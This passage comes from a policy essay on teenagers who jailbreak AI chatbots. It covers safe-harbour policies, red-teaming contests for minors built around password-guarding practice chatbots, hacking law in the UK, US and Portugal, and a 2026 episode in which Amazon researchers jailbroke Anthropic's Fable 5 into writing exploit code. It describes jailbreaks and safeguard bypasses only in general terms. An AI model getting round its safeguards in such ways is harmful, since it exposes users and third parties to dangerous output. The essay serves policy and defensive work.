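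The paper's most important condition was that the company should not be the sole judge of whether a researcher acted in good faith, as Meta and Anthropic were under their policies at the time. A promise gives a researcher little protection in a dispute if the company can withdraw it whenever the two disagree.

In January 2026 HackerOne published a standard safe harbour for AI research, which companies can choose to adopt. Those that do must treat good-faith testing as authorised, refrain from legal action, and support researchers if someone else takes action against them. They must also grant limited exemptions from their terms of service. The exemptions should reduce the risk of a ban, though they are narrower than a promise not to close accounts.

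HackerOne did not name any company that had adopted the standard. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond to a request for comment. In its guidance on an older safe harbour for security research, HackerOne says both sides in a dispute should look to common research practice. This is better than leaving the decision to the company, but there is still no independent referee.

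A hobbyist could easily fall outside these protections. Anthropic's policy, as quoted by CyberScoop, covers people who test "for the sole purpose" of finding a flaw to report. A boy who found a serious jailbreak while trying to make his friends laugh did not have that purpose, even if he reported it the same evening. HackerOne's version covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls. If a pupil jailbreaks a homework chatbot that another company built on a developer's model, the developer's promise may not protect him. No company can promise that prosecutors won't pursue him, either.

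Minors also face an age limit, and a safe harbour that covers their testing might not cover their use of a product meant for adults. Companies could easily fix this by promising not to ban anyone because of the age they give in a good-faith report, or at least by letting a parent or teacher send the report for them.

### How to build a route for under-18s

Organisers could build a route for young jailbreakers largely from things that already exist. It could start with a website that hosts its own practice chatbots, so nobody needs an account with an AI company. Like picoCTF, the site could admit people from 13 with a parent's involvement and forbid real names in usernames.

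Red-teaming competitions for teenagers should use chatbots that protect harmless secrets. In Old Dominion University's *LLM CTF Competition*, players try to get hidden flags out of AI models, and they need no coding skills or experience. A chatbot in such a competition might play a castle guard who must never reveal a made-up password, with each level harder than the last. Players face much the same challenge as in a real jailbreak without getting dangerous information, such as instructions for making a drug.

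Players who want to test real models could look for over-refusals, where a model refuses a harmless request. In one contest, Gray Swan offered $500 each to the 20 people who found the most. If a model refused a pupil's question about gas attacks in the First World War, the pupil could report it without seeing anything dangerous. Developers need to know about these mistakes too, because they annoy users and may tempt some to jailbreak. But finding them may be less exciting than breaking a rule, so it would not replace the password game for everyone.

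The rules need to fit on a page and specify exactly when players may discuss what they find. Players could publish their solutions to a practice chatbot as soon as the round ends, which gives them something legal to boast about. If they found a flaw in a real model, they would report it privately and wait to discuss it until the developer had fixed it or an agreed date had passed.

An adult could help him send the report. The FLARE-AI form, which Longpre and colleagues built after their comparison, has only six required fields. It can send one report to several developers and incident databases, which is useful because the same jailbreak sometimes works on several companies' models.

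Sexual images of children need a much stricter rule. In some places, possessing or sending them is an offence whatever the person's intention, so a teenager who saves one as proof of a flaw could get into serious legal trouble. Only one of the 12 existing systems that Longpre and colleagues examined gives guidance on such material. A route for minors should forbid participants to look for it and tell anyone who comes across it to stop, copy nothing and inform the adult in charge.

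Prizes can be small if many people have a chance of winning one. Gray Swan offered $100 each to the first 50 newcomers who succeeded in one of its contests. OpenAI's $50,000 reward for a single universal jailbreak would pay for 500 prizes of that size. A developer could also thank players by username when it fixes the flaws they reported, which costs even less.

Every player should know the name of an adult who will answer questions and reply to reports. Because a mentoring match that ends early may do harm, organisers should offer a personal mentor only to players who keep coming back, and only if the mentor can commit for at least several months.

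Older players could move on to supervised tests of real products, paid by the hour, and then to a short placement at a company. At 18 they could enter the adult contests with a record of good work. Some of those contests lead to jobs. Gray Swan (2025) reports that it hired more than ten contractors, several full-time employees and some interns from the Arena. In one contest, it offered the top ten players faster access to job interviews there and at the UK's AI Security Institute. But ten is very few among thousands of players, so organisers should not present this route as a path to a career.

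### Would it train attackers or reward mischief?

Some players would probably use what they learned on real models, much as Trabelsi's students seem to have tried attacks on their university's network. The added danger seems modest, because people without special training can already jailbreak models, and forums teach the methods without setting any rules. The danger would grow if the contest used realistic targets. Organisers should leave out anything to do with weapons or attacks on computers, and keep practice chatbots open between rounds so that players have somewhere legal to practise.

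The risk of rewarding misconduct is greater if companies invite only people they have caught jailbreaking, because others might jailbreak a model to get an invitation. If anyone over 13 can join, breaking the rules brings no advantage. Prizes should also reward only what players do in the contest, never a jailbreak they posted elsewhere beforehand.

It is harder to guarantee that no player will see something disturbing. Solyst and colleagues asked for prompts suitable for school, but when a 14-year-old typed "why is my" into Google's search bar, a suggestion about a wife yelling made them uncomfortable. Inappropriate content made up about 3 per cent of the problems participants recorded. A text-only chatbot with a narrow role and a second filter on its output should be safer than an open-ended image generator, but players still need to be able to stop without losing points and to reach an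 adult quickly. Morales-Navarro and colleagues went further, providing the phones, computers and accounts and keeping staff in the room whenever the teenagers used them.

### Who benefits from the work?

Contests can give companies a lot of testing for little money. The first HackAPrompt drew over 3,000 participants, who wrote over 600,000 prompts, according to Kuka of Learn Prompting. That is about 200 each, and most participants would have won nothing. Gray Swan's 2025 terms gave the company an irrevocable, worldwide licence to use and share entries for any purpose. One teenager in the study by Solyst and colleagues suspected that companies would ignore their reports because "they just want money".

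This objection is strong only when a company uses the results. A game with a made-up password is no more exploitative than a chess tournament. But if a developer asks teenagers to test a product before release, it should pay them by the hour and give minors the same bounty as adults for the same flaw. The licence to use their entries should cover only safety work and research, since a 14-year-old can't sensibly agree to any use forever. Organisers who publish entries should also remove personal details from the text itself. HackAPrompt warned entrants in its 2023 terms that anything personal in a prompt would become public along with it.

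### Reaching teenagers who actually jailbreak

A contest advertised through science clubs would mostly attract teenagers who were never likely to cause trouble, a selection problem that all voluntary programmes share. AI companies can reduce this problem in an unusual way, by showing the invitation to users whose accounts keep triggering jailbreak warnings. The contest would still be open to anyone.

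Few of them would accept, so a test of the scheme could miss its effect if it measured everyone who was invited. Suppose a company shows the invitation to 100,000 such users and one in 200 signs up. If the contest halves the share of those 500 people who attempt another harmful jailbreak, from 30 to 15 per cent, the rate across all 100,000 users would fall by only 0.075 percentage points, which is far too little to notice.

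The organisers could instead draw lots among the 500, giving half of them a place now and the rest a place six months later. About 120 people per group would be enough to detect a fall from 30 to 15 per cent, by the same formula as for a trial of warnings, so 250 per group would leave room for dropouts and smaller effects. Researchers would still need to check public forums and ask participants about other companies' models, to find jailbreaks that the company's systems missed.

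## What could governments change?

Governments could clarify when jailbreaking is illegal, protect people who report what they find, and fund help for the few jailbreakers who go on to commit crimes.

### When jailbreaking breaks the law

The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to obtain information by accessing a computer without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. The Supreme Court read the second part narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant had taken money to look up a number plate in a police database. This broke his department's rules, but the court held that it was not a crime under the Act because he was entitled to use the database. Under this reading, people exceed their access when they enter files or databases that are off-limits to them, whatever their reasons.

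Like the sergeant, a pupil who gets a chatbot to swear is allowed to use the system but uses it for a purpose its owner forbids. A prosecutor could reply that the safeguard is a barrier and that the pupil got around it. This argument seems weak when the model writes something new, and stronger when the jailbreak exposes something already behind a barrier, such as another customer's order. The court also left open whether a contract alone can put part of a computer off-limits.

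British law may give prosecutors more room. Section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 covers anyone who makes a computer perform a function to gain access to a program or data, knowing the access is unauthorised, even if he causes no damage. Access is unauthorised if he lacks consent for access "of the kind in question", so a company could argue that it consented to ordinary chats but not to jailbreaks. Prosecutors would still have to prove that he knew this, and a warning from the company would make that easier. This is another reason for companies to word warnings carefully and for prosecutors not to treat them as traps.

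Otherwise, breaking a company's terms is a breach of contract. Courts in both countries rarely enforce such contracts against children, so in practice the company's remedy is to close the account.

| What the teenager does | Probable legal position |
|---|---|
| Gets a chatbot to swear, using his own account | Breach of the company's terms |
| Jailbreaks an open-weight model on his own computer | No hacking offence, though the licence may forbid it |
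| Gets a shop's chatbot to reveal another customer's order | Possibly a hacking offence |
| Reaches a model with someone else's login | Probably a hacking offence, with or without a jailbreak |
| Runs an attack program that a model wrote on his school's network | A hacking offence, with or without a jailbreak |

Sometimes the output itself is illegal. In the UK, making a realistic sexual image of a child is a serious crime, even if it is made with a computer and nobody else sees it. US federal law also covers many such images. A threat normally becomes a crime only when someone sends it. Under the UK's Computer Misuse Act, making an attack tool is an offence if the maker intends it for use in a hacking offence, and supplying one is an offence if the supplier believes it is likely to be used that way.

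British teenagers may not realise that saving a chatbot's bomb instructions as a trophy could be an offence. Under section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000, anyone who keeps information likely to be useful to a terrorist needs a reasonable excuse. The law on all these outputs would be the same if the model had produced them without refusing first.

### What protects people who test in good faith

In May 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, meaning testing that aims to find or fix a security flaw and avoids harm. The policy is guidance that the department can withdraw, and it does not bind state prosecutors or prevent a company from suing. It also refers to security flaws, and it is doubtful that a chatbot has a security flaw just because someone can talk it into telling racist jokes.

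Researchers tried to close part of this gap by seeking an exemption from the ban in US copyright law on getting around technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. The US Copyright Office considers exemptions every three years. In October 2024 it rejected one for research into bias and other harmful output from AI models, finding that the researchers' main obstacles, such as closed accounts, did not come from the ban. The next decision is due in October 2027, but even a favourable one would not oblige a company to reopen anyone's account.

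Portugal has gone further, changing its cybercrime law in December 2025 so that some unauthorised testing is no longer punishable. The tester must aim only to find flaws and improve security, do no more than necessary, seek no profit beyond normal pay, and promptly report any findings to the owner and the national cyber security authority. Certain methods remain forbidden, including denial-of-service attacks and tricking people into revealing passwords. These conditions concern what someone does, so a 16-year-old could meet them as well as a professional could. But the law was written for flaws in computer systems, and a court might not accept a jailbreak as such a flaw.

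In December 2025 the UK security minister, Dan Jarvis, promised a statutory defence, a protection written into law, for researchers who find and report vulnerabilities (Computing's *Government to reform Computer Misuse Act*). Opposition MPs proposed a clause requiring a review within a year of whether such a defence was needed, according to TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 18* (2026), but it failed at the committee stage that February. In July, the government still planned to include the reform in a forthcoming National Security Bill (CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign mentioned as several peers call for CMA reform*).

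The defence may be very narrow. According to The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*, which relied on people briefed on the plans, the defence would cover only scanning of internet-connected systems. Researchers would have to stop as soon as they found a flaw, without confirming that it was real. Only British nationals with accreditation from the UK Cyber Security Council would qualify. About 300 people, or 0.4 per cent of the sector's workforce, have this accreditation.

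This would not help a hobbyist jailbreaker, because he is not scanning anything and a 15-year-old is very unlikely to be an accredited professional. Jen Ellis, who advises the government on cyber policy, told The Record that tying protection to certificates would "criminalise the individual, not the act". The government is reportedly worried that a broad defence would give criminals legal cover. Industry replies that countries with less restrictive laws, including Germany and the Netherlands, have reported no trouble prosecuting hackers.

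A better defence would depend on conduct, as in Portugal, and would explicitly cover bypassing AI safeguards. It could protect someone who used their own account, left other people's data alone, made no illegal images, and reported the jailbreak before publishing it, which a criminal would struggle to do. CyberUp, which campaigns for reform, wants a public-interest defence, according to Computer Weekly. Such a defence would resemble the tests that Dutch prosecutors already use. Jailbreaking alone is usually unlikely to lead to prosecution, though, so a new defence would mainly help by reassuring people who want to report jailbreaks.

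The same bill could also make life harder for young offenders. It would create a Cyber Crime Risk Order, which places controls on the behaviour of cyber criminals (Rowe, 2026, *Cyber law update in King's Speech 2026*). An order that kept a persistent offender away from certain tools might protect victims without sending him to prison. But breaching this kind of order is usually an offence, so a teenager could end up in court just for going online. Parliament could limit that risk by requiring a proven hacking offence before a court can impose an order on anyone under 18.

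### How the US government reacted to one jailbreak

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which combined its most capable model with strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's main investors, soon found a jailbreak and reported it to the company. Normally the matter would have ended there. But *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on 11 June in a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, and he did so the same day.

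On 12 June the government demanded that Anthropic fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model within 90 minutes. It then banned foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version for selected partners with fewer safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

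The jailbreak seems to have been minor. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a demonstration that found a few simple, already known vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, and that every other model the company tested, including some much weaker ones, could do the same.

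Anthropic had an obvious interest in finding this, but independent experts largely agreed. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the government to reverse its decision (Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026)). The signatories argued that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and a Chinese model could do the same work (Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026)). Security expert Katie Moussouris noted that the Amazon researchers had needed several manual steps to get their result (quoted in Willison (2026)).

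The government's letter to Anthropic did not explain its concern in detail, so outsiders can't fully judge its reasoning. Officials may have been worried about more than this jailbreak. Jassy had told the Treasury secretary he was concerned about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, and the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

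To fix the jailbreak, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also stops more of programmers' harmless requests.

An amateur with the same finding would probably have had the opposite problem, because he could not have told a cabinet member and his email might have waited for weeks among hundreds of others. If he had posted the finding online, officials could have learned of it before Anthropic could test it. Either way, he would have had no lawyers and no say in what happened next.

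The dispute has made governments more likely to hear about such reports. Anthropic promised to notify US officials of significant jailbreaks and to take part in a new government clearinghouse for vulnerabilities. It opened a channel on HackerOne for reporting possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. The announcement does not specify whether officials would learn a reporter's name. Teenagers should know this before they report a jailbreak, and the simplest rule would be to pass on the technique without the name.

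Anthropic is also drafting a jailbreak severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, which could prevent another overreaction. The scale scores a jailbreak on four points: how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others can obtain it. A jailbreak that makes a chatbot swear would score very low on the first two, even if it were widely known among students.

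The fourth point gives teenagers a practical reason to report privately, because posting a jailbreak on a forum makes it more severe. The scale is still a proposal, and the companies behind it have an interest in low scores, so an independent body should be able to check their scoring.

### Should police diversion cover AI misuse?

Cyber Choices can already deal with a teenager who uses AI to break into a computer, because that is an ordinary hacking offence. It is harder to decide whether police should also take referrals for jailbreaking alone.

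The potential number of referrals is a strong argument against having schools and companies refer young jailbreakers to police. If the survey by Grosse and Ebert is representative, about 9 per cent of UK adults had tried to get past a chatbot's refusal by mid-2024. The same share of England's roughly 3.7 million secondary pupils would be about 330,000. If schools and companies referred one in 100 of them, police would receive 3,300 referrals, more than three times as many as Cyber Choices received in over seven years.

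Most of those pupils would have done nothing illegal, so this would be net-widening on a large scale. A referral does not give anyone a criminal record, but police may still keep information about the person. In England, the enhanced background checks required for many jobs with children can include relevant police information even if it never led to a conviction. A harmless joke made at 14 would probably not appear, but teenagers and their parents can't be certain of that.

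The benefit is also uncertain. Nobody has tested diversion for AI misuse, and the Dutch Halt trial found no reduction in reoffending. Police would have to pay for officers' time, and pupils who had attacked real systems might wait longer for a visit.

A sensible rule would be to accept a referral only when there are signs of an offence against a person or someone else's computer, whether or not AI was involved. Officers could note whether the teenager used a jailbreak, an ordinary chatbot or an open-weight model. This would take almost no effort, and in a few years the records would show how often jailbreaks matter in youth crime. Police should also set a date for deleting the details of anyone who turns out to have committed no offence.

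### What schools should be told

Teachers will often be the first adults to find out that a pupil is jailbreaking AI. England's statutory safeguarding guidance, *Keeping Children Safe in Education*, covers hacking and other cyber-dependent crime, and suggests Cyber Choices for pupils who may be at risk. A teacher who reads it could reasonably assume that jailbreaking a homework chatbot belongs in the same category.

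One more paragraph could prevent that. It might advise schools to apply their normal behaviour rules when a pupil gets a chatbot to swear, and to consider Cyber Choices only if a pupil has attacked a computer, used someone else's login or tried to do either. If a pupil has made sexual images of a classmate, staff should follow the existing safeguarding procedures at once and should not copy the images. The paragraph should also say where to report a flaw in the school's chatbot, because a pupil who found one may have helped the school.

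There is no direct evidence that such guidance changes what pupils do. The case for it is that schools already deal with many young people who misuse computers, and a teacher can respond within a day.

The guidance would take little staff time. England has about 24,000 schools, so if one member of staff at each spent an hour on the new material, the total would be 24,000 hours, or about what 15 people work in a year. The main danger is that it could alarm teachers into referring more pupils. The department could test for this by giving the new text to a random selection of schools a term early, then comparing how many pupils they and the other schools refer, and for what.

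### A neutral place to report jailbreaks

A teenager who finds a serious jailbreak may not want to tell the company, which could ban him, or the police. Governments could fund an independent body to take his report. It would check that the jailbreak works, pass it to every affected developer, and agree on a date after which he may talk about it. It would also reply to him and, if he liked, arrange for the developer to thank him by username.

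The UK already has a similar service for a much more sensitive problem. Report Remove, run by Childline and the Internet Watch Foundation, lets under-18s confidentially report sexual images of themselves and have them removed from the internet. This suggests that an independent charity can take difficult reports from children, though it does not show that young jailbreakers would use such a service.

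The new body should keep a reporter's identity confidential unless somebody is in immediate danger. It should not accept illegal images, and should explain why before anyone tries to send one. Companies would also need to promise not to ban people for what they report through it, because a company might recognise the conversation and close the account even without being given the reporter's name.

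Official support for the idea is growing, but mostly for organisations. In September 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre backed public disclosure schemes for ways around AI safeguards. In October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced changes to another bill that would cover the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses (Muncaster, 2026, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*). The government tabled an amendment on 19 October, with details to follow in later rules (Telecompaper, *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). None of these measures gives a 15-year-old a contact for reporting a jailbreak.

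The UK's AI Security Institute could test the reports, since it already tests leading models, but according to Muncaster, the US government had blocked its access to some of them until shortly before Narayan's speech. A British body would therefore need either a US partner or agreements with the developers that do not lapse in a diplomatic dispute. The body should also stay separate from the institute, because teenagers may see any government office as the police.

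On a rough estimate, this would be affordable. If the body received 2,000 reports a year and spent two hours on each, it would need two or three full-time staff. Even with management, legal advice and the cost of running models, it could probably operate for less than £1 million a year. The number of reports could be far higher, though, if people used AI tools to write them.

An early check by such a body might also have calmed the Fable dispute. Testers could have found out in hours whether other models could do the same thing, and officials would have had reason to trust an answer that did not come from Anthropic or one of its investors.

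The body is unlikely to draw harmless teenagers into police records as long as it really is independent. If police could search its files, they would have a list of young people who had admitted to breaking the rules.

### Which teenagers should get a mentor?

Whether mentoring is worth funding depends mainly on who receives it.

Suppose mentoring a teenager for a year costs £2,000 and reduces the reoffending rate from 15 to 11 per cent, as it might if the average effects in other research applied to young hackers. The programme would then spend £50,000 mentoring 25 teenagers to prevent one from reoffending. That could be good value if some of the offences were serious, since a single attack cost Transport for London £29 million.

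Suppose the programme accepts harmless jailbreakers, of whom only 1 per cent would otherwise commit an offence. If mentoring reduces that by the same proportion, the programme would have to support about 375 jailbreakers to prevent one from offending, at a cost of £750,000. They might enjoy it and learn a lot, but a government that wants to prevent crime should spend the money on teenagers who have already attacked something.

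Funding should last long enough for mentors to keep their promises, because mentoring relationships that end within a few months may do harm. A three-year grant for 50 teenagers is probably better than a one-year grant for 150. If a charity runs the scheme and lets teenagers apply directly, they can get help without any contact with the police.

### Paying only for programmes that someone will evaluate

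Governments have funded programmes for young hackers for over a decade without learning whether they work. The easiest way to find out is to make a comparison group a condition of funding. The Youth Endowment Fund, which the Home Office set up in 2019 to find out what keeps young people out of violence, already expects the projects it funds to take part in evaluations. A fund for young hackers could copy its rules.

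Nobody knows whether these programmes help, so turning away a teenager for the sake of an experiment is not clearly unfair, though some staff will object that it is. A programme with too few places could fill them by lottery, which is at least as fair as an officer's guess about who will benefit. If it has enough places, it could run the randomised trial of workshops that Bada and colleagues recommended.

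The choice of outcome determines whether such a trial is practical. Proven computer offences are too rare, but self-reported hacking is much more common. If 23 per cent of the comparison group still hacked after three years, and the programme reduced this to 15 per cent, the trial would need:

7.84 × (0.23 × 0.77 + 0.15 × 0.85) ÷ 0.08² ≈ 373 people per group

At its average rate of about 140 referrals a year, Cyber Choices could recruit 750 people in a little over five years. It would take longer if many refused or stopped answering, as most did in the Cambridge survey. A joint trial with the Dutch police would be quicker and would show whether the results hold in more than one country.

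Surveys cost money, both for interviewers and for rewards large enough to persuade an uninterested 17-year-old to answer. If that takes a tenth of a programme's budget, the programme may have to take a tenth fewer participants, which is reasonable if the survey is to find out whether the rest benefit.

An evaluation also creates records, and these would be unusually sensitive because participants would be confessing to undetected crimes. A university should hold the answers under a legal guarantee that police cannot obtain them. Without that guarantee, teenagers who are still hacking would have a strong reason to lie.
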